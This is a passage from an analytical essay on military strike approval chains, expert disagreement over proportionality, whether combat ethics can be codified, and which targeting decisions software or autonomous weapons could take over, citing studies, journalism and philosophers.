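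A callous officer with enough experience could spot the mattresses too. McDowell is more interested in what the commander does with the facts. The rockets may hit a town tonight, the commander's own troops are close by, and children may be asleep in the school. On his account, a wise commander sees which of these facts should decide the matter, and no ranking drawn up in advance could have picked it out. *Collateral kids*, by the lawyers Provost and Wijenayake (2024), is an article about how attackers should weigh children's lives, while the casualty worksheet counts a child and an adult alike.

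Part of McDowell's theory fits badly with the law of war. He says that a virtuous person does not weigh reasons against each other. When a courageous person needs to stand firm, for example, the danger is "silenced" rather than outweighed, so it gives them no reason at all to run away. The proportionality rule, by contrast, requires the commander to weigh the expected deaths against the military advantage, and the deaths still count if the strike goes ahead. Hursthouse's version fits better because she holds that a virtuous person who rightly chooses the lesser evil will still feel regret, and may owe something to those who were harmed. A commander can accept McDowell's doubts about rules without accepting that a good reason silences the others.

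### Does rank select for wisdom?

If practical wisdom exists and takes decades to acquire, sending dangerous strikes to a general for approval seems sensible. A general has probably seen more wars, more mistakes and more of their consequences than a colonel. On this view, the casualty cutoff is a crude way to identify the strikes that need wisdom, and the approval chain sends them to the people most likely to have it.

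But armed forces promote people for administrative skill, success in earlier commands and the ability to get on with superiors, as well as for practical wisdom. Politicians choose defence secretaries for other reasons. If McDowell is right that nobody can fully have one virtue without the others, an officer with real courage would also notice what matters to a family on the ground. But a promotion board could easily mistake boldness for courage.

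Distance makes this worse, because practical wisdom depends on particulars and the general usually knows fewer of them than the crew does. Much of what reaches headquarters is a summary, and whoever wrote it has already decided which facts matter. If the analyst thought the mattresses were too trivial to mention, even a wise general could not take them into account. A general can ask to see the video, but must first suspect that the summary left something out.

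### When experience can be trusted

In 2009 Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, psychologists known for opposing views on expert judgment, tried to settle when professionals' intuition deserves trust. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plausible plan, imagined carrying it out and acted on it if it seemed to work, and they were often right. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army in the 1950s. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, but results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

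Kahneman and Klein largely agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that intuition is the recognition of patterns stored in memory, and that it becomes skilled only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and people must be able to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Burning buildings often show signs that they are about to collapse, and a fire commander soon finds out whether he read them correctly. Long-range political forecasting meets neither condition, and experts who tried it did no better than ordinary newspaper readers.

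In "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein list warfare and poker among the activities that are uncertain but regular enough for skill to develop. That supports trusting an experienced officer's sense of where an ambush is likely. But they also stress that most professionals are skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. An earlier review they cite found real expertise among photo interpreters, but poor performance among intelligence analysts and court judges. Approving a strike involves all three kinds of work: reading an image, inferring what people are doing and passing judgement.

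Applied to strikes, the test gives different answers for different parts of the decision:

| What the approver must judge | What the approver can learn afterwards |
|---|---|
| Will the bomb hit the aim point? | Usually clear within seconds, from video |
| Does the garage hold rockets? | Sometimes clear, for example if they explode |
| Who is inside the house next door? | Often nothing reliable, or a finding months later |
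| Would these deaths be excessive? | Nothing that the result alone can settle |

Commanders get good feedback on whether a strike hit its target, but poor feedback on whom it killed. No public study appears to have tracked what individual approvers learn about the people killed in strikes they approved. Official investigations miss many deaths, so most approvers probably hear about only some of their mistakes. The Pentagon took more than two weeks to admit that the Kabul drone strike had killed a family, and did so after reporters had investigated.

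The feedback commanders receive may teach them the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein recall an early twentieth-century doctor who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, so he was infecting them himself. Similarly, if a drone crew mistakes plumbers for fighters and records the dead men as fighters, the strike looks like a success and everyone involved grows more confident. Official language can also hide a lesson. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) recounts that the military described the hospital at Kunduz as "mistakenly struck" and the civilian deaths in a 2019 strike as "accidental". Both descriptions may be accurate, but they direct attention to bad luck rather than to the judgement that led to the strikes.

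Confidence does little to distinguish skilled commanders from unskilled ones. Kahneman and Klein explain that people feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is thin and repetitive. This describes the eight hours of video before the Kabul strike quite well. They recommend an exercise called a premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster and spends two minutes writing down why. Even a general without unusual wisdom could use it before a planned strike, by telling the staff to assume that a family has died and asking each of them how it happened. Someone might then mention the mattresses.

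Experience does not reliably beat simple rules, even in professions that keep better records. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professionals' judgements with those of a formula. The formula did better in 63 studies, the two did about equally well in 65, and the professionals did better in only 8. Researchers could check the outcomes in these studies, such as whether a patient had a throat infection. Nobody can check in the same way whether four deaths were excessive, so the studies provide little evidence about the moral part of the decision.

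### Do experts agree on how many deaths are too many?

When there is no outcome to check, researchers can still examine whether experts agree with one another. Researchers in Klein's tradition often identify experts by their peers' opinion, which works only if the peers agree.

*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) applied this test to the proportionality rule. It surveyed 289 academic experts on the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 American citizens. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, each participant read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much harm to civilians would be legitimate. The researchers then checked whether experts gave similar answers, whether the answers changed with relevant facts, and whether irrelevant influences changed them.

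The academics and officers responded well to the relevant facts and understood the principle in the abstract, while the ordinary citizens did not do well. But neither the academics nor the officers reached reasonable agreement on their answers. De Wijze and his colleagues conclude that civilians cannot rely on the rule for protection, even when both sides in a war try to obey it.

An invented example shows how experts can understand a principle and still disagree. Suppose three officers each state the most civilian deaths they would accept to destroy a minor target, and then a target twice as valuable:

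| Officer | Minor target | Target twice as valuable | Would approve a strike on the minor target expected to kill 8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | No |
| B | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| C | 50 | 100 | Yes |

All three double their answer when the target's value doubles, so all three respond correctly to the change. Each is using the same formula:

**acceptable deaths = coefficient × military value**

If the minor target has a value of 1, the coefficients are 2, 10 and 50. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, told the institute that nobody can say what this coefficient should be. The team had hoped experts would help find it, "but they couldn't".

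This is a serious problem for an approval chain. If Officer A is the colonel and Officer C the general, a strike referred upward goes ahead, but if they swap jobs, it stops. In both cases the general reverses the colonel's decision, and nothing in the chain makes the general's decision better.

Answers also varied by nationality. Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian casualties than American officers, and the extent of agreement differed greatly between Americans and others, among both academics and officers. McDowell's theory could explain some of this. If shared habits of response keep judgement consistent, armies with different habits may well reach different answers. But his theory gives an outsider no neutral way to tell which army sees the matter correctly. The survey is also a weak guide to what either army will do in a war. Three years after it appeared, Israel let mid-ranking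 officers risk 20 civilian lives in a strike.

### Is wisdom missing or only rare?

Critics could object that a survey removes the details that practical wisdom works on, such as the mattresses, unless the researcher includes them. Janina Dill, a scholar of the ethics of war, faced this criticism over her own survey. She replied in Just Security that even after a commander has considered all the context, someone must still judge how much the military advantage is worth. She seems right about that judgment, because more detail about the school might bring officers closer on the facts without changing how many deaths each of them would accept. The best test would be to repeat the 2020 experiment with full target files, which nobody seems to have done.

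*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2024) supports the more encouraging half of the result. It describes an experiment in which 331 lawyers and legal academics judged the proportionality of targeted killings, and their judgements also responded to the relevant facts. Experts seem to know what counts for and against a strike, but they disagree about how much weight to give it.

The law is also meant to allow some disagreement. Bohrer points out in *Proportionality in military force at war's multiple levels* that reasonable commanders often give the same considerations different weight, and that the law was deliberately made flexible instead of setting a clear numerical line. This is a fair defence of moderate variation between commanders, but a poor one when the variation is so wide that a family's survival depends on which officer is on duty.

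McDowell would deny that disagreement proves there is no right answer. He says that a person in a hard case may run out of arguments, be left saying "But don't you see?", and still be right. A good description can sometimes persuade the other person. Wisdom may also be rare, so a survey of several hundred ordinary officers could show wide disagreement even if a few saw every case correctly.

This defence keeps practical wisdom as an ideal but is little help in approval chains. If wise officers are rare, an armed force has to find them before it can send them its hardest decisions. It can't identify them by their confidence, their rank or the agreement of their peers. Someone who believes in practical wisdom but can't tell who has it can't settle the dispute when Officers A and C each say that the other isn't seeing it.

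*In Bello Proportionality* (2022), by three of the researchers behind the experiment, argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It nevertheless proposes viewing proportionality through Aristotle's virtue ethics. Amichai Cohen, who directs the Israel Democracy Institute's programme on national security, concludes instead that armies should be judged by the steps they take before an attack and by how they investigate the harm afterwards.

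Both proposals focus on how a commander decides rather than on the number of deaths. Under either one, a general who never asked who lived next door can be criticised however many people died. But Officers A, B and C could all study the file carefully, feel the weight of the decision and still set their limits at 2, 10 and 50.

Armed forces could test how well officers judge the facts of a strike. They could give officers the files of old strikes whose results investigators later established on the ground, hide the outcome, and ask who was in the building. Officers who repeatedly recognized that families were inside would have earned some trust on that question, whatever their rank. Armed forces could also use the files to compare how many civilian deaths each officer would accept, but this wouldn't show whose limit was right.

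## Do approval levels show that combat ethics cannot be codified?

Officers disagree widely over how many civilian deaths are too many, and armed forces have not settled the question by writing the answer into their orders. They send the hardest decisions to someone more senior. It is tempting to read this as a concession that no rule could do the job:

1. If anyone could write down the right answer for the hardest strikes, armed forces would write it down.
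2. For the hardest strikes, armed forces name someone to decide instead.
3. So nobody can write down the right answer for the hardest strikes.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The second premise is roughly true, although a general deciding on the garage must still obey outcome rules such as the ban on attacking civilians. The first is doubtful because it assumes that armed forces would recognise the right answer, want it in writing and then have no other use for an approver.

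Even if armed forces did concede that combat ethics cannot be codified, the concession would show only what they believe. Expertise in bombing doesn't make generals authorities on which moral rules people could eventually write.

### The philosophers' version

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used a similar claim against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human involvement once someone has switched them on. John Danaher, a legal scholar, sets out their argument in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015):

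1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that better technology could never remove, unlike complaints about poor sensors or faulty targeting. They also hoped the objection would not apply to driverless cars.

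Purves, Jenkins and Strawser defend the second premise by citing other philosophers, chiefly John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy, a leading moral particularist. Particularists reject the idea that people reach right answers by applying universal principles to particular situations, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* explains. The three add that even philosophers who believe in moral principles often think it takes judgement to apply them. The three leave open whether judgement requires consciousness, practical wisdom or the ability to adjust principles and intuitions until they fit together, but they think a programmed machine could have none of these.

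They mostly cite philosophy and writing about robots and war, and they cite no approval rules, rules of engagement or targeting doctrine. The argument from approval levels would therefore give their second premise a new kind of support, from the people who make these decisions, but only if armed forces name approvers *because* they cannot write the answers down.

### Other reasons to name an approver

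Suppose someone handed an armed force a complete and correct rulebook for strikes. The force would probably keep its approval levels anyway:

| Reason for approval levels | Why the rulebook would not remove it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Better information at headquarters | A perfect rule gives the wrong answer if the facts are wrong | Staff at Bagram had the no-strike list that the gunship crew at Kunduz lacked |
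| Control of subordinates | Troops can misapply or evade a rule | Talon Anvil called its strikes self-defence |
| Political risk | A morally justified strike can still start a crisis | A lone truck near a border needs approval from Washington |
| Accountability | The public still wants a named person to answer for deaths | General McKenzie took public responsibility for the Kabul strike |
| Secrecy | The fewer people who have the full rulebook, the less likely the enemy is to get it | The casualty cutoffs were usually secret |

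Secrecy matters because an enemy who knows a precise rule can use it to avoid attack. David Deptula told Defense Daily that if the law banned every attack that was certain to kill civilians, fighters would have a reason to surround themselves with civilians. If the limit were four civilian deaths, they would have a similar reason to keep five civilians nearby. An armed force might therefore show the full rulebook only to a few senior officers and tell everyone else to ask them.

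Some limits on strikes have little to do with the ethics of the strike itself. The Joint Staff says its estimation method can accommodate policy limits that go beyond the law of war, such as those based on the sensitivities of foreign partners. A code of combat ethics would not tell a commander which ally was close to leaving a coalition.

The history of approval levels also fits these explanations better than it fits the argument that combat ethics cannot be codified. If approval levels marked the point where rules can no longer settle the decision, they should move down when someone finds a better rule. But in the autumn of 2015 they moved down to save time, and outside war zones they have changed with the party in the White House. Nobody claimed to have found a rule that made the riskier strikes easy to decide.

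Technology has also drawn more people into these decisions. Peter Gersten told Defense Daily that nobody discussed a casualty limit as such before September 2001. The theatre commander, or sometimes a pilot or tank crew, made the judgement. Armed drones then sent live video to headquarters and gave people there time to discuss the target, so lawyers and others joined in. More people took part because they could see the target before the strike, not because the ethics of bombing had become harder to write down.

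### How much approval levels prove

The existence of approval levels is only weak evidence that combat ethics cannot be codified. Suppose someone gives a 50 percent chance that combat ethics has no complete code. Suppose also that armed forces would have approval levels 95 percent of the time if no code were possible, and 90 percent of the time if one were. Learning that approval levels exist should then raise that person's estimate from 50 percent to about 51 percent.

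Now picture 100 armed forces in each situation. Of the 100 for which no code is possible, 95 have approval levels, as do 90 of the others. That makes 185 armed forces with approval levels, and 95 of them are in the first group:

**95 ÷ (95 + 90) ≈ 51 percent**

Learning that approval levels exist should move the undecided person from 50 percent to about 51.

These figures are invented, but 90 percent is not unreasonably high. If each of the five reasons in the table had only a 40 percent chance of leading an armed force to set up approval levels, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 percent.

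The result depends on how likely approval levels would be in a world with a complete code:

| Chance of approval levels if a code is possible | Chance if no code is possible | A 50 percent belief that no code is possible becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 51% |
| 50% | 95% | 66% |
| 20% | 95% | 83% |

The last row applies only if four out of five armed forces with a perfect rulebook would let junior officers apply it without higher approval. That is hard to believe, since even the bank with a perfect loan test needed approval limits. Counting more armies adds little evidence, because most of them have the same reasons for approval levels and several have adopted American or NATO procedures.

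### The missing test for "excessive"

The content of the rules is better evidence than the existence of approvers. The Joint Staff's 2015 instruction is very detailed about a target's surroundings. Analysts must treat a canvas tent as an outdoor place and a cemetery as a protected site, but they may ignore an irrigation ditch less than 3 metres wide. But the fifth basic question is whether the harm would be "excessive", and the instruction gives no test for that. French doctrine has the same gap. CICDE calls its estimation method rigorous, but says only that the result will help the decision-maker weigh the risk to civilians against the military advantage.

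Organisations usually write down what they can. The Joint Staff settled the status of a ditch but did not define "excessive", perhaps because it had no definition to give.

The final approver in the chain also seems to rely on judgement. Under the old American rules, a strike above the casualty cutoff went to a general, a defence secretary or a president, who had to apply the same test of whether civilian harm would be "excessive". A tax official, by contrast, may pass a difficult case to a specialist who has a longer manual. Gersten says that when commanders had to exceed the cutoff, they relied on the basic law of armed conflict and their own judgement of proportionality. The unpublished STAR instruction may contain further criteria, but no public account describes a formula in it.

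Suppose these two features, a missing test and an approval chain that ends with a person, are 90 percent likely if no code is possible and 60 percent likely if one is. They would then raise the undecided person's belief that no code is possible from 51 percent to about 61 percent, which is a real shift but far from proof.

These features would still be fairly likely if a correct code of combat ethics existed, partly for legal reasons. Customary international law develops from what states do when they believe the law requires it. The Joint Staff warns against treating its method as state practice of this kind. If the United States wrote down a ratio of civilian deaths to military advantage, other governments and courts could hold it to that ratio in later wars. Leaving "excessive" undefined avoids that risk, whether or not a correct ratio exists.

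The drafters of the law of war also expected humans to apply it. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a commentary on the work of the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, stresses that the law's frameworks were designed around human capacities and limitations. The drafters therefore had little reason to write a test that someone without moral judgement could apply.

### What armed forces have codified

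Armed forces have written more of combat ethics into rules than the argument against codification implies they could. The no-strike list puts hospitals off limits, at least provisionally, so nobody has to work this out again for each hospital.

Militaries have even put numbers on the trade-off between civilian casualties and the value of a target, which is supposed to be impossible to quantify. Six defence officials described to Military Times a sliding scale of allowable civilian casualties in the war on Islamic State, based on the target's value and location. Gersten recalled similar cutoffs, which were far higher for Osama bin Laden than for a low-level commander. A code for proportionality would look roughly like this, with a number of allowable civilian casualties for each kind of target.

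Someone who thinks no code is possible can reply that writing numbers down doesn't make them right. The scale may have reflected what officials in Washington would tolerate at the time, and it was also meant to determine who could approve a strike. This reply is fair, but it weakens the original argument, which assumed that armed forces had nothing to write down.

The casualty cutoff that the Pentagon dropped in 2018 was a rule for deciding which strikes needed higher-level approval. Even if it did that poorly, its failure is only weak evidence that no more detailed rule could identify which strikes were right.

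A rule for when to ask a superior is still a rule. Knowing when a decision is too grave to take alone is part of acting well, and armed forces reduced much of that knowledge to comparing two numbers, though imperfectly, as the example of the plumbers showed. A better objection is that "ask the general" specifies what the colonel should do, but not what should happen to the garage and the family beside it. A rulebook that ends there is complete only if someone could also write down what the general should answer.

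### No code, no known code or no publishable code

The argument from approval levels runs together three claims:

- Combat ethics has no complete code, so nobody will ever find one.
- A code may exist, but nobody has found it.
- A government that had a code could not afford to publish it.

Military practice best supports the claim that nobody has found a code of combat ethics. Armed forces train thousands of officers, lose targets while waiting for approval and worry about prosecution. A code they trusted would help with all of this, but they show no sign of having one. The 2020 survey of officers and academics did not establish how many deaths a given military value can justify, which is only one part of such a code.

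The claim about publication also has some support. Obama could announce his near-certainty standard because few voters would object to it. A government that announced how many neighbours it would kill to reach a bomb maker would face outrage at home and show the bomb maker how many civilians to keep around him. The Joint Staff marked even its 2015 method as not approved for public release. But these risks cannot fully explain the lack of a code, since governments can keep one secret. None of the secret limits that have come to light, such as Israel's order of October 2023, gives a full method for telling a right strike from a wrong one.

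Approval levels provide little evidence about whether a code of combat ethics exists. Before the eighteenth century, navigators had no reliable way to find their longitude at sea, although governments offered large rewards for one. Clockmakers and astronomers eventually found a method, so an observer in 1700 would have been wrong to infer from captains' guesswork that longitude could not be calculated.

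Those who deny that a code exists can fairly argue that a long, well-motivated search with no result is some evidence for their view, but it is unclear how hard armed forces have searched. They have tested bombs for decades but have published no comparable work on what "excessive" means.

A philosophical argument would support this claim more directly. *Can Morality Be Codified* examines four kinds of theory that hold that a true and coherent set of principles captures the whole of morality, and concludes that none succeeds. Whether that is correct depends on the arguments about each theory, so a general's actions could not confirm or refute it.

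Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) take a mathematical approach in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They construct an admittedly artificial case in which a robot has two options and one is clearly better, but the robot provably cannot work out which. They rely on the halting problem, Alan Turing's discovery that no procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. In a simplified example, opening a gate saves five people if a certain program stops and kills them if it runs for ever. The moral rule, to open the gate if the program stops, is easy to write, but no procedure can apply it correctly to every possible program. This is a limit on calculation, so it would also apply to a wise general who had no better way of analysing programs.

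Arandjelović, who thinks combat ethics can be codified, argues in *A Case for 'Killer Robots'* that this looks impossible because human judgement is inconsistent. People judge similar cases differently from one day to the next and disagree with one another, so no tidy set of rules matches all their judgements. On this view, critics who demand a code that captures human judgement hold machines to a higher standard than people.

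Inconsistent judgment probably explains part of the difficulty of codifying combat ethics, and a good code would not need to reproduce every lapse. But removing the lapses would not settle what the code should say. Three officers who would accept 2, 10 and 50 deaths for the same target could each be perfectly consistent, and someone would still have to choose which limit to adopt.

In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, MacIntosh (2016) points to structural similarities between law and morality, and defends letting machines formulate, administer and enforce law, including the law of war. Someone with his view would see a general's discretion more as a gap in the law than as wisdom. Approval levels cannot settle whether combat ethics can be codified, because both sides can accept that armed forces currently leave decisions about the hardest strikes to a person.

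### If no code exists, can a machine still judge?

Even if moral judgement cannot be codified, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also need their first premise, that a machine could judge only by following a code. They defend it only briefly, and it is now the more vulnerable of the two premises. In 2015, Danaher objected in Philosophical Disquisitions that a machine might learn from many examples without anyone first stating the principles behind them. He also raised the possibility of copying the workings of a human brain in a computer. Brain copying remains speculative, but learning from examples has since become the standard way to build AI systems.

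Such a system still runs on instructions, and someone could print out every number inside it. But a colonel couldn't learn from the printout why four deaths were too many, so a machine might give good answers without anyone having an ethical code in the ordinary sense. In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, however, Bellaby argues that autonomous weapons can't be full ethical agents because their coding restricts them, and that the complexity of machine learning only gives the impression that they make their own decisions.

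In *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?* (2018), Burri avoids the dispute. She denies that a targeting decision is always morally flawed simply because a machine made it. In a passage that Arandjelović quotes, she argues that autonomous weapons need not be sophisticated moral thinkers if a conscientious commander uses them only where they can recognise sufficient conditions for permissible harm. The commander supplies the judgement beforehand by choosing the setting. If combat ethics cannot be codified, that would then limit where machines could act, but would not rule out their use everywhere.

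Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, doubts that proportionality is a special obstacle, calling it a computational task at which machines do better than people. This argument is incomplete because even if a machine could estimate the deaths and military effects of a strike better than any analyst, someone would still have to specify how many deaths those effects are worth.

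Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that a machine might make fewer mistakes, both about the facts and in carrying out an attack. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20 percent of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5 percent of the time. Over 100 attacks, the soldier would hit 20 wrong targets and the machine 5. It is hard to justify the 15 extra deaths to the victims by saying that the soldier understood why killing them was wrong. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller criticises opponents of autonomous weapons who refuse to compare machines with human soldiers.

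Purves, Jenkins and Strawser reply that whoever kills in war must act for the right reasons. As Dombrovszki recounts, they compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier who obeys every rule of war but is unmoved by the harm he causes. Many people would still object to sending an army of such soldiers.

That objection does not depend on whether ethics can be codified, because they would still object to the sociopath if he followed a complete code perfectly. Purves and Jenkins later moved further from the question of codes in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, written with Skerker, which traces the problem to disrespect for the people the weapon kills and to a "martial contract" among combatants. If they are right, letting a machine apply even a perfect rulebook for strikes would be unacceptable.

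## Which strike decisions could be delegated to a machine?

An approval chain splits a strike decision among several people, so an armed force could hand part of it to a machine and leave the rest to people. Software could estimate civilian harm, recommend targets or decide which cases to refer to a person. It could also hold engagement authority for strikes below some threshold.

| Role | What approval chains imply | In use in late 2026 |
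|---|---|---|
| Estimating harm | Much of the work is already arithmetic, and the estimate does not authorise a strike | Software that searches for civilian sites near a target |
| Recommending targets | Proposing a target is separate from approving it | Widespread in American and Israeli operations |
| Deciding when to refer a case | The old casualty cutoff did this by comparing two numbers | American policy says autonomous weapons must stop or ask the operator if they cannot keep within set limits |
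| Holding authority below a threshold | Doctrine grants authority to commanders, who answer for its use | Mainly defensive systems, such as ships' guns that fire at incoming missiles under supervision |

### Estimating harm

The software company Palantir makes a tool that searches a circle around a proposed target for places such as schools, hospitals and homes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the command chooses the radius and the data, which always include the no-strike list. Another Palantir program can scan videos, photographs and news reports for signs of civilians, and staff accept or reject what it finds.

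This kind of search would probably have flagged the hospital at Kunduz but missed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, because the databases had the wrong address for the embassy.

David Deptula welcomes such tools but told the magazine that he would not use them in a war with China. He expects such a war to involve thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, with few civilians near the most important ones. A defence official replied that speed puts civilians at much higher risk, and that Chinese jamming could send weapons off course. If commanders followed Deptula's advice, they would drop the software check in the war where people had the least time to do the checking themselves.

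The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 staff to nine during 2025 while developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments, according to *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). The assistant may help the remaining staff work faster, but fewer people are left to notice its mistakes.

### Recommending targets

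Every American regional command uses Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines information on a digital map, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Anthropic's AI model Claude reportedly helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran (NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

CNN reported that Hegseth told senators "AI is not making lethal decisions". That may be true of formal authority, but in Aghion and Tirole's model of a busy superior, whoever prepares the recommendation in effect decides the cases the superior has no time to study.

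The best-known example is Israel's Lavender system. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants, and at one point had marked as many as 37,000 of them as suspects. The army had checked a sample and found that about 10 percent were marked wrongly. Officers still often spent only about 20 seconds on a name before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

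One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 working days. An error rate of 10 percent would put 3,700 people on the list by mistake. Confirming that the target was male would not have caught the error if he was a man with the same name as a militant, or one using a militant's old phone.

The Israeli military replied that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using AI to identify terrorists. It said analysts had to examine each target independently. Calling Lavender a database does not answer the complaint about the 20-second human check. Records of how long analysts spent on each target would help settle the dispute, but the military does not appear to have published any.

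### How volume empties approval of content

An officer approving strikes for eight hours without a break would have four minutes for each of 120 requests, enough to watch some video and ask a question. With 1,200 requests, the same officer, with the same rank and formal authority, would have 24 seconds for each, barely enough to read a summary.

The larger number is no longer far-fetched. During the war with Iran, the retired admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News that American forces were processing about a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a study for the British defence institute RUSI, reports that one European general wants to identify 3,000 a day. Three officers working successive eight-hour shifts would have about 86 seconds per target at Montgomery's rate and 29 seconds at the general's.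 Giving each of the 3,000 targets four minutes would take 25 officers working eight hours each.

Real commands divide the work among more people, and staff may have studied a target years before the war. Tollast and colleagues attribute the speed of the first American strikes on Iran to decades of data. Using old reviews to save time is safe only if somebody checks that they are still accurate, and the file on the school in Minab was reportedly out of date.

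Britain is building a Digital Targeting Web to connect its sensors, commanders and weapons. One of its principles is "automation by default, human by exception". Another is that legal and ethical checks "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues object that a check is an extra step and cannot make the process faster. That is true of a check a person must carry out in full, but software can make some checks quicker. Several practitioners they interviewed doubted that such rigorous safeguards were needed, because Britain's enemies do not feel bound by them.

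The evidence from the three countries is uneven. The Israeli evidence comes from officers describing their own practice, while the American figures give the number of targets but not how carefully anyone reviewed them. The British evidence mostly concerns plans. All three point to the same danger, which is that software produces recommendations much faster than an armed force can train people to judge them.

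### Arkin's ethical governor

One response is to build the limits into the weapon. In 2007 the American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a report on research that the US Army funded. He named it after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. The robot's other software would propose an attack, and the governor would test it in two steps:

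1. It checked the attack against constraints written in formal logic. Some were prohibitions based on the laws of war, and others were obligations based on the mission's orders and rules of engagement. The attack could proceed only if it broke no prohibition and at least one obligation required it.
2. It then compared the available weapons and aiming points, looking for a combination that would destroy the target without excessive damage to its surroundings. If it found none, it blocked the attack.

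In a simulation, the governor stopped a drone from attacking fighters who had gathered in a cemetery.

Arkin's design left many decisions to people, who wrote the constraints, authorised the mission and accepted responsibility for it beforehand. An operator could also override the governor. People had to tell the system how much damage a target's military importance could justify, which is the number that officers and academics could not agree on. The design largely assumed that the robot could correctly identify what its sensors detected.

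No armed force appears to have fielded a general governor of this kind. Palantir's search of the no-strike list covers a small part of the same function, but it gives information to a person and does not block the weapon. Arkin later supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they met international standards, but he opposed a permanent ban because he thought robots might eventually spare more civilians than soldiers do.

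### Should machines decide the low-harm cases?

A more modest proposal is to divide strikes by casualty estimate, as the approval chain does. A machine would decide those with a low estimate and refer the rest to a person. It could approve the attack on the isolated barn, but the garage with a family next door would still go to the general. People would then have more time for the cases that seem most dangerous.

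The weakness is that a misidentified target looks like a low-harm case. Software that wrongly identified the three plumbers with their pipes as fighters would approve the strike on its own, and it could repeat the mistake in hundreds of strikes before anyone noticed.

One remedy is to count the people under attack as possible civilians:

**expected civilian deaths = expected bystander deaths + (chance of misidentification × people targeted)**

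If there is a 20 percent chance that the three men are civilians, and the strike would kill them all, the estimate of civilian deaths rises from 0 to 0.6. A rule that referred every case above 0.5 to a person would refer this one. But the remedy works only if the machine can measure its own uncertainty. If the software wrongly puts that chance at 1 percent, the estimate is only 0.03 and the strike goes ahead.

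Referring more cases also uses up the time that the proposal was meant to save. Suppose software considers 1,000 possible strikes during one officer's shift. It expects no civilian deaths in 900 of them, but in 40 of those 900 it has mistaken civilians for fighters. (These figures are invented.)

| What the machine refers | Cases referred | Misidentified targets included | Officer's time per case |
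|---|---|---|---|
| Any estimate above zero | 100 | 0 of 40 | 4 minutes 48 seconds |
| Also any case in which it is less than 90% confident | 250 | 25 of 40 | 1 minute 55 seconds |
| Also any case in which it is less than 99% confident | 600 | 35 of 40 | 48 seconds |

Under the strictest rule, the officer reviews 35 of the 40 mistakes and has less than a minute to spot each one. No one reviews the other five, because the machine assigns them high confidence.

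Besides approving a strike or referring it to an officer, a machine could send another drone for a closer look or decline to attack. A force could make refusal the default until an officer had finished reviewing the case, which would protect civilians but mean losing some real targets.

### Can a machine tell when to ask?

Researchers have had some success with this in medicine. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) built CoDoC, a system that learns from past cases when to rely on an AI's reading of a scan and when to leave it to a doctor. On British breast-screening data, it produced 25 percent fewer false alarms than the usual practice of two doctors reading each scan, without missing more cancers. It also cut the doctors' workload by 66 percent.

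In Sweden's MASAI breast-screening trial of more than 100,000 women, software sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, so a person read every scan. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that this found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read every scan, and reduced the number of readings by 44 percent. An armed force could similarly use software to decide how many people should review a proposed strike, without letting it approve any strike alone.

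These results may not carry over to war. Doctors can eventually learn whether a patient had cancer, which gives the software reliable answers to learn from, but armed forces often never find out whom they killed. An enemy, unlike a tumour, can also try to deceive the software by sending false radio signals or hiding among civilians, and is likely to change tactics once a machine has learned the old ones.

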